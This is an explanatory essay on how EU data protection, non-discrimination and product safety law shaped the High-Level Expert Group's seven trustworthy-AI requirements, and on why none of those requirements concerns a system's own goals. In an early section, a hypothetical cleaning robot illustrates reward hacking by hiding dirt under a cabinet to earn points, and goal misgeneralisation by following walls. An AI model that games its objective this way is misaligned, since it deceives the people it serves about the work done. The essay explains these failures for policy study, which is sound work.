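# How data protection, non-discrimination and product safety law shaped the lists of trustworthy AI properties

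## What is a trustworthy AI list, and what is missing from it?

A trustworthy AI list is an official or semi-official list of properties that artificial intelligence (AI) systems should have. Governments and international organisations began publishing many such lists around 2019. Typical entries are privacy, fairness, transparency, safety and human oversight. Most lists are voluntary, and their intended readers are developers, public bodies that buy software, and legislators.

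The best-known European list comes from the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence (HLEG), whose 52 members the European Commission appointed in June 2018 from technology companies, universities and non-governmental organisations. According to the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), the group released a first draft in December 2018, received more than 500 comments, and presented the final guidelines on 8 April 2019. The group held that trustworthy AI should be lawful, ethical and robust, and derived seven requirements from these three properties.

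| Requirement | What the experts wanted |
|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | People can make informed decisions, and someone can supervise the system |
| Technical robustness and safety | The system is secure, accurate, reliable and reproducible, with a fallback plan |
| Privacy and data governance | Developers protect personal data, check its quality and control access to it |
| Transparency | People know that they are dealing with an AI system, and can get an explanation of its decisions |
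| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | The system avoids unfair bias and is accessible to everyone, whatever their disability |
| Societal and environmental well-being | The system benefits all people, including future generations, and spares the environment |
| Accountability | Auditors can examine the system, someone answers for its outcomes, and people whom it harms can obtain redress |

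The guidelines were not binding, but the experts attached a checklist organised under the seven headings. From June to December 2019 they invited organisations to try it and report back through a survey and interviews. A revised version for self-assessment followed in July 2020. The checklist covers only the seven headings, so the choice of headings affects what developers who use it check.

Other bodies drew up similar lists. The governments of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) endorsed five principles in the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019): inclusive growth and well-being, human rights and democratic values (including fairness and privacy), transparency, robustness and safety, and accountability. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that publishes voluntary technical guidance, named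 seven characteristics of trustworthy AI in 2023, among them safety, security, privacy and the management of harmful bias. The EU's AI Act of 2024 made comparable properties, including data quality, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and robustness, compulsory for the systems it classes as high-risk.

### Three bodies of law

Long before anyone wrote these lists, organisations that used software to make decisions, or sold machines with software in them, were subject to data protection, non-discrimination and product safety law. In the EU, some of this law consists of regulations and some of directives. *An American's Guide to the EU AI Act* (Kaminski and Selbst) explains that a regulation binds people and companies directly, whereas a directive instructs each member state to pass its own law within certain limits.

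Data protection law governs what organisations do with information about identifiable people. The main European statute is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the EU passed in 2016 because member states had implemented a 1995 directive in widely differing ways. It protects the people whom the data describe, and its chief duties fall on the controller, the person or organisation that decides why and how to process the data. Someone who believes a controller has broken the rules can complain to the national data protection authority and, if its answer is unsatisfactory, sue the authority in a national court, which may refer questions to the EU's Court of Justice. The GDPR does not cover information that concerns no identifiable person, such as photographs of an empty room.

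Non-discrimination law binds those who provide jobs, services and other opportunities, such as employers, shops, landlords, insurers and schools. It protects people from being treated worse because of certain characteristics, which in the EU are chiefly sex, racial or ethnic origin, religion or belief, disability, age and sexual orientation. Most of the EU rules are directives, so the details vary from country to country. Protection also varies by characteristic. The rules on racial discrimination cover housing and education as well as work, while those on age and religion cover only work. The rules apply regardless of the technology used, so an employer who rejects applicants because of their ethnic origin breaks them whether a manager or a program made the selection.

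Product safety law places duties mainly on manufacturers, with lesser duties for importers and distributors. It protects the health and safety of users and bystanders, and in the EU it also supports trade, since a product that meets the common rules can be sold in every member state. Manufacturers must assess a product's risks before selling it, and national authorities can order unsafe products off the market. Kaminski and Selbst describe the AI Act as built, at its core, on this regime. In their account, the Act differs from the GDPR because its institutions monitor products on the market and do not hear cases about fundamental rights, and because it gives individuals no right of redress of their own.

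All three bodies of law place their duties on people and organisations, but those duties can cover the inner workings of machines. Product law has regulated brakes and wiring for decades by setting requirements that manufacturers must meet, and a legislator could in principle do the same for the goals of an AI system. To find out whether any legislator did so, we need a clear idea of what such a goal is.

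### One cleaning robot and four meanings of "what it is for"

*A definition of AI* (2018), by the High-Level Expert Group on AI, gives the example of a system that cleans the floor of a room when the floor is dirty. A camera takes a picture, a reasoning module works out from the picture whether there is dirt, and if there is, the module sends a signal that starts a vacuum cleaner. If a company made such a robot and sold it to a hospital, at least four different things could count as the robot's purpose.

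One is the *operator's purpose*, the reason the hospital runs the robot. The hospital wants fewer infections, but it might also have a less respectable reason, such as filming how long the human cleaners rest. The robot would be the same in either case, because the purpose is a fact about the operator.

Another is the maker's *intended purpose*, the use the company states in the manual and sales material, which here is cleaning dry, hard floors in large buildings. If the hospital sends the robot into a flooded laundry, the operator's purpose differs from the intended purpose, although the machine is working exactly as designed.

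The *training objective* is a quantity that engineers choose for the system to increase or decrease while it learns. The HLEG describes two common forms. In supervised learning, engineers give the system many pictures labelled with the right answer ("clean" or "dirty"), and the training procedure adjusts the system's internal connections to make the error between its answers and the right ones as small as possible. In reinforcement learning, the system receives a reward signal after each decision and changes its behaviour to collect as much reward as it can. Suppose the company used reinforcement learning and gave the robot one point for every minute in which the camera picture showed no dirt, a rule that few people at the hospital will ever hear of.

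The last item is the *system's own goals*, meaning what its behaviour in fact works towards, whether or not anyone intended it. If the robot learned during training to push dirt under a cabinet, the picture would look clean and the robot would earn points, but dirt would build up under the cabinet. The robot's behaviour would then work towards a clean picture, which matches the training objective but not what the company and the hospital wanted.

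A system's own goals can also differ from the training objective. Suppose instead that all the dirt in the building where the robot learned lay along the walls. A robot that followed the walls would have scored as well there as one that looked for dirt, so training would not have favoured either one. In the hospital, where people drop things in the middle of the corridor, the wall-following robot drives past the mess and scores nothing. Researchers usually call the cabinet case specification gaming or reward hacking, and the wall case goal misgeneralisation.

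Saying that a system has a goal here does not imply that it has a mind, wishes or feelings. An observer infers the goal from the system's behaviour, by changing its surroundings and seeing which result it keeps bringing about. For example, an observer could put the dirt in the middle of the room and see whether the robot goes to the dirt or to the wall. The inference can be uncertain because several goals may fit all the behaviour observed so far. For a very simple device, the word "goal" is hardly more than shorthand.

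The HLEG wrote in its paper that current AI systems receive a goal from a human being and "do not define their own goals". In the sense the group meant, this is true of the robot with the cabinet, because an engineer wrote the rule about points. The robot's behaviour nevertheless works towards something that nobody asked for. So even when a human being supplies the goal, the system's own goals, in the sense defined above, may not be the ones that person intended.

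### The requirement that is not there

A *goal requirement* is a listed requirement about the system's own goals, rather than its results, its data or its operator's purposes. For example, a list might require developers to establish what the system's behaviour works towards, including in conditions unlike those of its training, and not to release the system if that differs from what they specified.

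Suppose two robots leave equally clean floors in every test the company runs, but the behaviour of one works towards clean floors and that of the other towards pictures that look clean. The test rooms contain no cabinets, so nobody sees a difference. A requirement about results would treat the two robots alike, whereas a requirement about goals would oblige the company to look for the difference before a customer with cabinets found it.

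By that standard the 2019 list has no goal requirement. Privacy and data governance would cover the robot's pictures if they showed the nurses. Non-discrimination would matter if the robot served some wards worse than others and the neglected patients shared a protected characteristic. Human oversight ensures that somebody can switch the robot off, but this helps only once that person has noticed something wrong. Transparency comes closer, because a good explanation of why the robot drove to the cabinet might reveal its goal. But a developer meets that requirement by explaining the decision, whatever the explanation is. Under accountability, the experts wanted auditors to be able to assess algorithms, data and design processes. An auditor might well find the rule about points, which is the training objective, but the list has no requirement for judging it.

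Technical robustness and safety is the entry on the list that comes closest to a requirement about goals, since a cleaning robot that hides dirt is arguably neither accurate nor reliable. But the requirement, as the Commission summarises it, concerns how the system performs. A developer can satisfy it with a good performance record and never ask which of several possible goals produced that record. If testers could try every situation a system will ever meet, a strict requirement about results would catch everything that a goal requirement catches. They cannot do this, especially for systems that operate in many settings and act with some freedom.

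The omission of goals from the lists needs explaining because the experts themselves defined AI in terms of goals. In December 2018, the month of the first draft of the guidelines, the High-Level Expert Group on AI proposed an updated definition of AI systems as systems that humans design and that, "given a complex goal", perceive their environment and decide on the best actions to achieve it. The OECD definition, as its Council revised it in 2023, likewise refers to systems that work for "explicit or implicit objectives". But the definitions mention goals only to delimit what counts as AI. They impose no duty on anyone concerning which goals a system may have or how a developer should find out.

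Writers on the subject easily confuse two questions. The origin question is where the listed properties came from, such as whether the experts took privacy from data protection law, moral philosophy or engineering practice. The absence question is why the experts did not also list a requirement about the system's own goals.

Knowing where the seven requirements came from would not explain why a requirement on goals is missing. Even if all seven descend from existing law, the experts might have considered an eighth, on goals, and dropped it because nobody knew how to test for it, because the members from industry objected, or because most of the group thought the problem belonged to a distant future. In any of those cases, the law would have shaped the seven requirements but played no part in the omission. Conversely, even if robustness came from engineers and well-being from philosophers,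 legal habits of thought might still have kept goals off the list, for example by leading the drafters to look for harms to identifiable people and for an organisation to hold responsible.

The two questions also call for different evidence. Borrowing leaves traces in the text, such as shared vocabulary, citations, and duties that match an older statute point by point. An omission leaves few such traces, so one has to look at what the drafters knew, what they discussed and what other groups did with the same problem. The HLEG's membership makes it hard to assume, without further inquiry, that nobody involved could have thought of a goal requirement. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge, which studies threats to the survival of humanity, reported on the day of publication that its co-founder Jaan Tallinn was one of the 52 experts and that its researchers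 Haydn Belfield and Shahar Avin had contributed advice. The group was thus in contact with people whose concerns about AI went well beyond privacy and discrimination.

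## Where did the European list say its requirements came from?

The expert group's official account is that it derived ethical principles from fundamental rights, then turned those principles into requirements concrete enough for a developer to act on. Nathalie Smuha, a lawyer who coordinated the group at the Commission, and Luciano Floridi of the University of Oxford, one of its 52 members, have also described the process. Both had a stake in the result, so their accounts are most reliable where the published texts support them.

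### What the Commission asked for

In April 2018 the Commission presented an AI strategy that covered investment, preparation for social and economic change, and a suitable ethical and legal framework. Smuha (2019), in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, explains that under this strategy the expert group had to write ethics guidelines for the people who develop and use AI, and policy and investment recommendations for the EU institutions and the member states. The guidelines could not be binding, because expert groups have no power to make law, and advice on changing the law belonged in the recommendations. Ethics and law were therefore already separated in the group's assignment.

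The Commission also wanted the group to build on published ethical principles and turn them into practical guidance. Denmark, Finland, Germany and the United Kingdom had begun similar work, and Smuha argues that many different codes would confuse organisations operating in a single European market. The group first met on 28 June 2018, had to give the Commission a draft by the end of that year and a revised text three months later, and held nine meetings before it adopted the guidelines. Its rules called for consensus but allowed any member to write a dissenting opinion, and all 52 members signed the guidelines.

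A committee of that size, with nine months to agree, has good reason to start from material its members already accept. The group drew on two such sources, existing law and familiar ethical codes.

### From rights to principles

The group's first theoretical input came from the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies (EGE), a body of academics that advises the Commission. An EGE representative presented its work at the first meeting. The EGE's *Statement on Artificial Intelligence, Robotics and ‘Autonomous’ Systems* (2018) is dated 9 March 2018, the day the Commission published its call for experts. The EGE proposed ethical principles based on the EU Treaties and the Charter of Fundamental Rights.

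Many of the EGE's concerns, including safety, responsibility, privacy and explainability, reappeared in the seven requirements a year later. The EGE also argued for human control. It held that autonomy, in the philosophical sense, is the capacity to set one's own norms and choose one's own purposes, and that only human beings have it. It concluded that machines cannot bear moral responsibility and that people must be able to intervene in decisions about people. The EGE took the phrase "meaningful human control" from the debate on autonomous weapons, which lies outside the three bodies of law described in the previous section.

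The EGE came close to the missing requirement when it asked, under the heading of explainability and transparency, which values AI systems "effectively and demonstrably serve". For the cleaning robot, the answer would be clean pictures. The EGE went on to ask which values underlie policies and the design of machines, and it concluded that human beings ought to decide which final goals are worth pursuing. But it did not say there how to find out whether a machine works towards the goals people have decided on.

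The High-Level Expert Group on AI adopted the EGE's starting point. Its *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, published on 18 December 2018, described a chain from rights to principles to values and gave one worked example. The right to human dignity leads to the principle of autonomy, because if people have inherent worth, they should be free to make choices about their own lives. Autonomy leads to informed consent, because people can choose freely only if they know enough about what they are choosing.

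The example of informed consent is of limited help, because informed consent is not one of the draft's ten requirements. The experts wrote that they had derived all ten from the rights, principles and values in their first chapter, but they did not set out the steps for each one. They also conceded that the relationship between rights, principles and values only appears linear, and that "values may often precede fundamental rights and/or principles". The derivation may therefore describe how the experts justified the list better than how they came to write it.

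The experts had practical reasons for choosing rights as the foundation. Smuha calls the choice an important step towards common ground in a group whose members came from very different professions. She adds that human rights are among the most plausible candidates for a morality that people everywhere could accept. The experts argued that decades of agreed practice with fundamental rights would reduce uncertainty for users, investors and innovators. The digital rights organisation Access Now also welcomed the choice, writing in *Algorithmic accountability* that the principles can draw force from their explicit grounding in human rights. These are good reasons to present a list in the language of rights, wherever its contents came from.

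### Four principles from medicine

The experts named a different source for the principles themselves, which they took from AI4People, a project whose 2018 paper had Floridi as its first author. The AI4People researchers had examined the EGE's nine principles along with 36 others from documents such as the Future of Life Institute's Asilomar AI Principles, the Montreal Declaration for Responsible AI, and a report by a UK House of Lords committee. They sorted them all under four headings: beneficence (do good), non-maleficence (do no harm), autonomy and justice.

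Those four headings come from medical ethics. In a footnote, the experts credited the principles to Tom Beauchamp and James Childress and cited their textbook *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*. As a precedent for deriving ethical principles from fundamental rights, they pointed to the Oviedo Convention of 1997, in which members of the Council of Europe agreed rules for biology and medicine. In May 2019 Floridi, in *Establishing the rules for building trustworthy AI*, confirmed that AI4People's research had informed the principles behind the guidelines. He was describing the influence of his own work, but the footnotes of the December draft also credit that research.

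Medical ethics guides what doctors and researchers do to patients. It needs no principle about the aims of a scalpel or a drug, because these have none. An ethics of AI that starts from the same four principles could easily lack a principle about the aims of the AI itself. This is only a conjecture, since the AI4People researchers did ask what the medical principles lacked. They added a fifth principle, explicability, which requires that people can understand how a system works and that someone is accountable for it. So they saw that software differs from a scalpel, but the difference they singled out was that its workings are hard to follow.

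Beneficence came nearest of the five principles to a demand about what AI should work towards, but the draft's examples are objectives that people deploy AI systems to achieve, such as protecting democracy, providing good, low-cost public services, and meeting the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals. In the cleaning robot example, these objectives belong to the operator's purpose. A hospital could satisfy them all with a robot that pushes dirt under the cabinet, as long as nobody noticed.

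The group dropped beneficence as a principle, and the final guidelines contain four: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability. Smuha counts whether to include beneficence among the most controversial points in the group's discussions, and notes that the dividing lines often did not match the members' backgrounds as academics, company representatives or campaigners.

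### From ten requirements to seven

The experts listed the ten requirements of December 2018 in alphabetical order to stress that all were equally important. Two concerned data (its governance and people's privacy), two concerned human control (oversight of autonomous systems and respect for people's own autonomy), and two concerned equal treatment (non-discrimination and "design for all", meaning that people of any age or ability can use a system). The other four were accountability, robustness, safety and transparency.

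A six-week open consultation followed and drew more than 500 comments. On 22 January 2019 the group also heard from representatives of the member states. According to Smuha, commenters asked for closer links between the chapters, more attention to the context in which a system operates, and advice on what to do when two requirements conflict. The experts responded to the last request with a section on trade-offs. Some comments contradicted one another, especially those on longer-term risks from far more capable systems, and the group was just as divided on that subject.

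The experts reduced the draft's ten requirements to seven. They merged eight of them into four pairs: human oversight with human autonomy, robustness with safety, privacy with data governance, and non-discrimination with design for all. Transparency and accountability stayed as they were. Societal and environmental well-being was the only new heading, but the draft had already dealt with collective well-being under beneficence and with damage to the environment under non-maleficence. When the experts removed beneficence from the principles, part of its content seems to have moved to the requirements. Smuha gives no specific reason for the mergers, though they fit the commenters' wish for a better integrated text. The law blog Inside Privacy, in *EU High-Level Working Group Publishes Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, likewise found that the final version kept many of the draft's core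 elements within a more streamlined framework.

The order of the list changed too. In note 35 of the final guidelines, the experts explain that the seven requirements follow the order of the related rights in the Charter. The two orders match fairly well. Privacy, non-discrimination, well-being and accountability appear on the list in the same order as the Charter's articles on data protection (Article 8), non-discrimination (Article 21), environmental protection (Article 37) and the right to an effective remedy (Article 47). Transparency, which comes between privacy and non-discrimination, is harder to place. Its closest match is probably people's right of access to data about themselves, which is also in Article 8.

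However, the order of the requirements is weak evidence of where they came from, because the experts had listed nearly all of the same content alphabetically less than four months earlier. The Charter therefore accounts for the order, but it may have had little to do with how the experts chose the requirements.

### The component that the guidelines leave aside

The definition of trustworthy AI also changed between the two versions. The December definition had two components. One was what the experts called "ethical purpose", meaning respect for fundamental rights, applicable regulation, and core principles and values. The other was technical robustness, which they thought necessary because even people with good intentions can cause harm if they have not mastered the technology.

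The experts attributed "ethical purpose" to "developers, deployers and users of AI" rather than to the AI system. Their scheme separated these people's intentions from the harm they might cause unintentionally. It had no separate category for a system that competently pursues the wrong goal. A robot that skilfully hides dirt, although everyone involved meant well, would count as a failure of technical mastery, in the same class as a robot that crashes or misreads a picture.

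Many commenters thought that the draft mixed up law and ethics, and some suspected "ethics-washing", the use of voluntary principles to fend off binding rules. Smuha reports that the group set up a small legal task force to go through the text and remove anything that could give this impression. Some of the confusion arose because the experts had treated fundamental rights sometimes as moral entitlements and sometimes as rights that a court can enforce. The task force's work led to the three components of the final version, which required a system to be lawful, ethical and robust.

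The guidelines made lawfulness a condition of trustworthy AI but explicitly left it outside their scope. *How the EU can achieve legally trustworthy AI* (Smuha et al., 2021) describes them as confined to "ethical" and "robust" AI, and sees the Commission's later proposal for an AI Act as an attempt to supply the lawful part. Yet several of the seven requirements rely heavily on law. In the European Commission's summary, the privacy requirement includes full respect for data protection, which the GDPR already requires of any organisation that processes personal data in the EU.

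In Floridi's view, the guidelines presuppose EU legislation, including the GDPR, and ethics guides what an organisation does once it complies with that legislation. He writes that the law provides the rules of the game but does not show anyone how to play well. In one of his examples, the law would allow a hospital to leave a medical decision entirely to an algorithm, but doing so would be unethical. In another, a designer makes a central heating algorithm less harmful to the environment than the law requires.

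The examples suit human oversight and environmental well-being, where the guidelines go further than the law, but they suit privacy much less well. If ethics begins where the law stops, we would expect a list of ethical requirements to focus on matters that no statute covers. A goal requirement would have been a natural candidate. Smuha's account helps explain the overlap with existing law, since she stresses that regulation already contains many of the ethical principles. On that view, the experts repeated legal duties because they considered them ethical duties too.

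The experts had partly taken their headings from law, and the headings then helped to shape a new law, the EU AI Act. In June 2019 the experts proposed in their policy recommendations that the EU consider making traceability, auditability and prior oversight compulsory for AI systems that could significantly affect people's lives. Recital 7 of the Act, one of the explanatory paragraphs before its articles, provides that the rules for high-risk systems should take the guidelines into account. Recital 27 lists all seven requirements by name, although as "non-binding ethical principles".

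### The ancestors of the seven requirements

The table below lists the most likely sources of each requirement and grades the evidence for them. "Citation" means the experts name the source in the draft or final guidelines. "Parallel wording" means they use the source's characteristic vocabulary without naming a particular text. "Resemblance" means only the general idea is similar.

| Requirement of April 2019 | Entries of December 2018 | Likely ancestors | Evidence |
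|---|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Respect for human autonomy; governance of AI autonomy | Data protection law and medical ethics (agency); the debate on autonomous weapons (oversight) | Citation for agency; resemblance for oversight |
| Technical robustness and safety | Robustness; safety | Research and engineering practice (robustness); product safety law (safety) | Parallel wording for robustness; resemblance for safety |
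| Privacy and data governance | Respect for privacy; data governance | Data protection law (privacy); machine-learning practice (data governance) | Citation for privacy; parallel wording for data governance |
| Transparency | Transparency | AI4People's principle of explicability; no clear ancestor in the three bodies of law | Citation for explicability; resemblance to duties to inform people in data protection law |
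| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Non-discrimination; design for all | Non-discrimination law; the UN convention on the rights of persons with disabilities | Citation |
| Societal and environmental well-being | None | The principles of beneficence and non-maleficence; no clear ancestor in the three bodies of law | Parallel wording for the principles |
| Accountability | Accountability | Liability law | Parallel wording |

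Non-discrimination is the requirement that most clearly comes from law. In the December draft, the experts distinguished direct from indirect discrimination and cited a 2000 EU directive on equal treatment in employment for the definitions, along with Article 21 of the Charter. Their use of a legal distinction is better evidence of a legal origin than a shared heading would be. The legal origin of the privacy requirement is almost as clear, since the draft requires full compliance with the GDPR and the final version also refers to privacy law (note 41). The final guidelines' discussion of human agency cites Article 22 of the GDPR, on decisions that software makes without human involvement (note 36).

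A citation proves that the drafters knew a legal rule and thought it expressed the same demand, but they could have reached the demand another way and added the reference afterwards. This may be true of the footnote on Article 22, because they also had a principle of autonomy from medical ethics, and either source would have been enough to put human agency on the list.

The draft links safety only loosely to product law. The experts defined safety as ensuring that a system does "what it is supposed to do" without harming users, resources or the environment, and called for processes to assess its risks. This resembles a manufacturer's duty to make safe products, but the experts cited no product statute beside the entry. The draft mentions safety legislation only in a general remark that existing regulation makes AI more trustworthy. The entry on robustness reads as if computer scientists wrote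 it. It covers fallback plans, such as handing control to a human operator, and the reproducibility of results, which was a growing concern among AI researchers at the time.

The data governance requirement also draws more on technical practice than on law, at least in the draft. The experts' main concern there was that developers should keep training data separate from test data. They warned that if photographs of the same person ended up in both sets, the test would be worthless. This rule is meant to make performance measurements accurate, and it would apply even to pictures of empty rooms, which the GDPR doesn't cover.

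Accountability is a borderline case. In the draft, the experts wrote about compensation, fault and no-fault insurance, which are terms from the law on who pays for damage. They also included ideas from elsewhere, such as an apology as a remedy for discrimination. They named no statute, so their vocabulary is the only evidence of a source.

Explicability and societal well-being have no clear source in any of the three bodies of law. Explicability came from philosophers who thought medical ethics needed an addition, and it resembles law mainly where it overlaps with duties to tell people what happens to their data. Well-being draws on concerns about society and the planet. In the draft, for example, the experts mentioned the computing power that AI consumes and the mining of minerals for batteries, which were not traditional subjects of these laws.

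These two entries are also relevant to why the list has no requirement about a system's own goals. They show that the group could add requirements that fit no category in the three bodies of law, and that it needed neither a majority of lawyers nor a supportive statute to do so. Any explanation based on law alone must therefore account for why the experts looked beyond the law for these two subjects but not for a system's own goals.

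## Which requirements came from data protection law?

Privacy is the only one of the seven requirements that the experts took almost entirely from data protection law. Transparency, accountability and human oversight have mixed origins. The experts placed accuracy under technical robustness, and it shares little more than a name with the accuracy principle in data protection law. The GDPR's principles date from a time when lawmakers worried mainly about computerised files.

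### Rules for people who keep files

In July 1973 the US Department of Health, Education and Welfare (HEW) published *Records, Computers and the Rights of Citizens*, an advisory committee's report on automated personal data systems. According to History of Information's *The Code of Fair Information Practice*, the committee recommended a code of five principles. Nobody should run a record-keeping system in secret. People should be able to find out what a file contains about them, stop its keeper from using the information for another purpose without their consent, and have mistakes corrected. Anyone who keeps such files should make sure the data are reliable for their intended use and take precautions against misuse.

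The report influenced the US Privacy Act of 1974, but The IT Law Wiki goes too far in calling its principles the basis of all later codes. *The Regulation of Digital Technologies in the EU* (Papakonstantinou and De Hert, 2022) traces European data protection law back to an act that the German state of Hesse passed in 1970. Sweden passed a national act in May 1973, two months before the American report appeared.

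Early work on data protection led to two international texts. The OECD's non-binding privacy guidelines of 1980 contained eight principles, including data quality, openness about how organisations use data, and accountability. Convention 108, a Council of Europe treaty of 1981, bound the states that ratified it and gave extra protection to sensitive data, such as data about health or religion. The EU's 1995 directive required member states to write much the same principles into national law. It also gave people a right, absent from the OECD guidelines, to refuse certain decisions made by software alone. France had enacted a similar rule in 1978.

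The EU replaced the directive with the GDPR, which applied from 25 May 2018. The Commission appointed the expert group the following month. Papakonstantinou and De Hert cite a 2019 survey in which more than two thirds of Europeans had heard of the GDPR, so many of the experts' readers probably knew some of its vocabulary.

For most of this history, lawmakers were regulating organisations that held information about people. Their rules covered whether an organisation collected the information fairly, kept it correct and secure, and let people see it. A filing system doesn't have goals in the way a trained AI system can, so lawmakers had no reason to write rules about a system's goals. The right to refuse automated decisions is different because it concerns what software does to people.

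### Privacy, and the duty to prove it

The table sets the GDPR's provisions beside the corresponding entries on the 2019 list. All the legal duties fall on the controller.

| Entry on the AI list | GDPR provision | What the controller must do | What the experts wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy and data governance | Articles 5, 25 and 35 | Collect no more personal data than necessary, keep them secure, build protection into the design, and assess risky processing in advance | Protection of personal data throughout the system's life, and checks on the quality of all data |
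| Accountability | Article 5(2) | Be able to demonstrate compliance with the data protection principles | Audits, reports of harm, and redress |
| Human oversight | Article 22 | Leave no decision with serious effects on a person to software alone, apart from three exceptions | Someone who can supervise the system and intervene |
| Transparency | Articles 5(1)(a) and 13 to 15 | Tell people what happens to their data and, for automated decisions, the "logic involved" | Explanations of decisions, documentation, and notice that one is dealing with AI |
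| Accuracy (part of technical robustness) | Article 5(1)(d) | Keep personal data correct and, where necessary, up to date | Correct classifications, predictions and decisions |

The GDPR and the experts' guidelines address different parties. If a hospital's cleaning robot photographs the nurses, the hospital is the controller, and the robot's manufacturer is not, as long as the manufacturer never receives the pictures and has no say in how the hospital uses them. Article 25 requires the controller to build data protection into its systems, but the manufacturer decides what the camera can record, and the GDPR only encourages manufacturers to take data protection into account (recital 78). The experts addressed developers directly. They also turned a duty of the organisation that uses a system into a property of the system. According to a summary by the law firm Simmons & Simmons, *European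 Commission Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019), AI systems should guarantee data protection throughout their lifecycle.

The experts also borrowed a procedure from data protection law. Under Article 35 of the GDPR, a controller that plans processing with a high risk to people's rights must first describe it, judge whether it is necessary and proportionate, and set out the risks and the measures against them. Simmons & Simmons noticed that the experts' "fundamental rights impact assessment" mirrors this duty. The experts' version covers a wider range of rights, and the AI Act later made such an assessment compulsory for some organisations that use high-risk systems (Article 27). But the assessor begins with what the system is supposed to do and asks whom it could harm. An assessor would describe the robot that pushes dirt under a cabinet as cleaning floors, and nothing in the procedure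 would prompt them to question that description.

Accountability has a more complicated origin. The GDPR defines it narrowly: the controller is responsible for complying with the principles in Article 5(1) and must be able to prove that it does. The OECD had used the word in much the same way in 1980. The experts' December 2018 draft used the vocabulary of liability law instead, but the final version emphasises audits, which brings it closer to the GDPR's duty of proof. The two still differ, because a controller proves its compliance with a fixed set of rules, whereas the experts wanted someone to answer for whatever the system causes.

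### When a score counts as a decision

Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A controller may make such decisions only if a contract with the person requires it, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. If the controller relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person reach a human, give their view and contest the decision.

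Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) points out that the EU's Court of Justice had no opportunity to interpret the article until 2023. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German agency that scores people on how likely they are to repay their debts and passes the scores to banks and other businesses. In 2018 a woman complained to the data protection authority in Hesse because SCHUFA had not given her all the information she wanted about her score. The authority sided with SCHUFA, and she went to court in Wiesbaden. SCHUFA argued that only its customers made decisions.

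The CJEU (2023) disagreed. The Wiesbaden court had found that a bank almost always refuses the loan if the score is too low. The judges held that where the bank relies so heavily on a score, calculating the score is itself a decision. Otherwise SCHUFA would not have to explain the score because it had decided nothing, and the bank could not explain it because it generally doesn't know how SCHUFA calculated it. The judges also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which controllers must observe even if nobody complains.

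The test in Article 22 of the GDPR has three parts: whether there is a decision, whether software alone produced it, and how seriously it affects the person. None of them concerns what the software was trained to achieve. If an agency replaced a model that predicts repayment with one that predicts how much a customer will pay in late fees, Article 22 would apply to both models in the same way. Other parts of the GDPR might apply to them differently, especially purpose limitation, which limits how an organisation can use data based on the purposes for which it collected them.

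The experts cited Article 22 in their discussion of human agency, but their idea of oversight is broader. It includes arrangements in which a person can intervene in every decision, monitors the system while it runs, or decides whether to use it at all. Article 22 gives a right to someone whom a decision has already affected, whereas the overseer on the AI list works for the organisation and can act without a complaint. The cleaning robot makes no decisions about individuals, so the experts' oversight requirement would apply to it but Article 22 would not. The article is therefore a plausible source for the idea that software should not have unchecked power over people, but it does little to explain why the experts wanted someone to oversee the system.

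### The dispute over a right to explanation

Transparency in the GDPR begins as a duty to inform. Under Article 13, a controller that collects data from people must tell them, among other things, who it is and what it will do with the data. Article 14 covers data obtained elsewhere, and Article 15 lets people request such information at any time. For the robot's pictures, a notice on the corridor wall might give people much of this information. For automated decisions, all three articles also require the controller to give "meaningful information about the logic involved".

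Lawyers disagreed about whether the GDPR gives people a right to have a particular automated decision explained. Recital 71 includes this right among the safeguards for automated decisions, but recitals help judges interpret a law and create no rights of their own. Article 22(3), which lists the compulsory safeguards, does not mention explanations.

In 2016 the Oxford researchers Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman wrote that the GDPR would in effect create a right to explanation. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi rejected this a year later. They emphasized that Article 22(3) doesn't mention such a right, and argued that controllers provide the information required by Articles 13 and 14 before making any decision, so it can only describe how the system works in general. Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied that information is meaningful only if people can use it, for example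 to contest a decision.

Floridi then joined the expert group, and his AI4People project supplied the principle of explicability. Someone who believes that the law does not guarantee explanations has a good reason to put them on a list of ethical requirements. The dispute supports the view that the experts added explicability to fill a gap in the law, although Floridi was only one of 52 members and the others may have had different reasons.

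The Court settled much of the legal question in a case from Vienna. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her not creditworthy. The agency disclosed a score that suggested her credit was very good, and explained only that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that the agency had to tell her more, or at least justify its refusal, but the agency gave her nothing further and the city authorities declined to enforce the ruling. An expert appointed by a Viennese court thought CK needed the mathematical formula, the value the agency had assigned her for each factor, and a list of other scores from the six months before and after hers.

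In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU recognised "a genuine right to an explanation" in Article 15 of the GDPR. It compared the regulation's language versions, in which the word for "meaningful" can be closer to useful, relevant, important or intelligible, and concluded that the information should be all of these. The court relied mainly on the right's purpose, reasoning that people cannot contest a decision effectively if they do not understand the reasons for it. Selbst and Powles had made a similar argument.

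The right is narrower in one respect than the Viennese expert wanted, because a complex formula or a full account of every step would not be an intelligible explanation. The judges suggested that it could be enough to tell CK how far different data about her would have changed the result. A company also cannot withhold everything by claiming trade secrecy. It must show the disputed material to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides.

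The judges wanted an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied". If the agency's real assessment of CK differed from the one it had sent her, it had to explain how it had reached the real one. Data protection law comes closest to a system's own goals here, because the explanation has to match what the software did, not what the company said about it. A candid account of the model that predicts late fees might well reveal the model's purpose. But the agency could instead list the data it used and show which changes would have raised the score, without mentioning the training objective. Even if it did disclose the objective, Article 15 gives courts no standard for finding that objective unacceptable.

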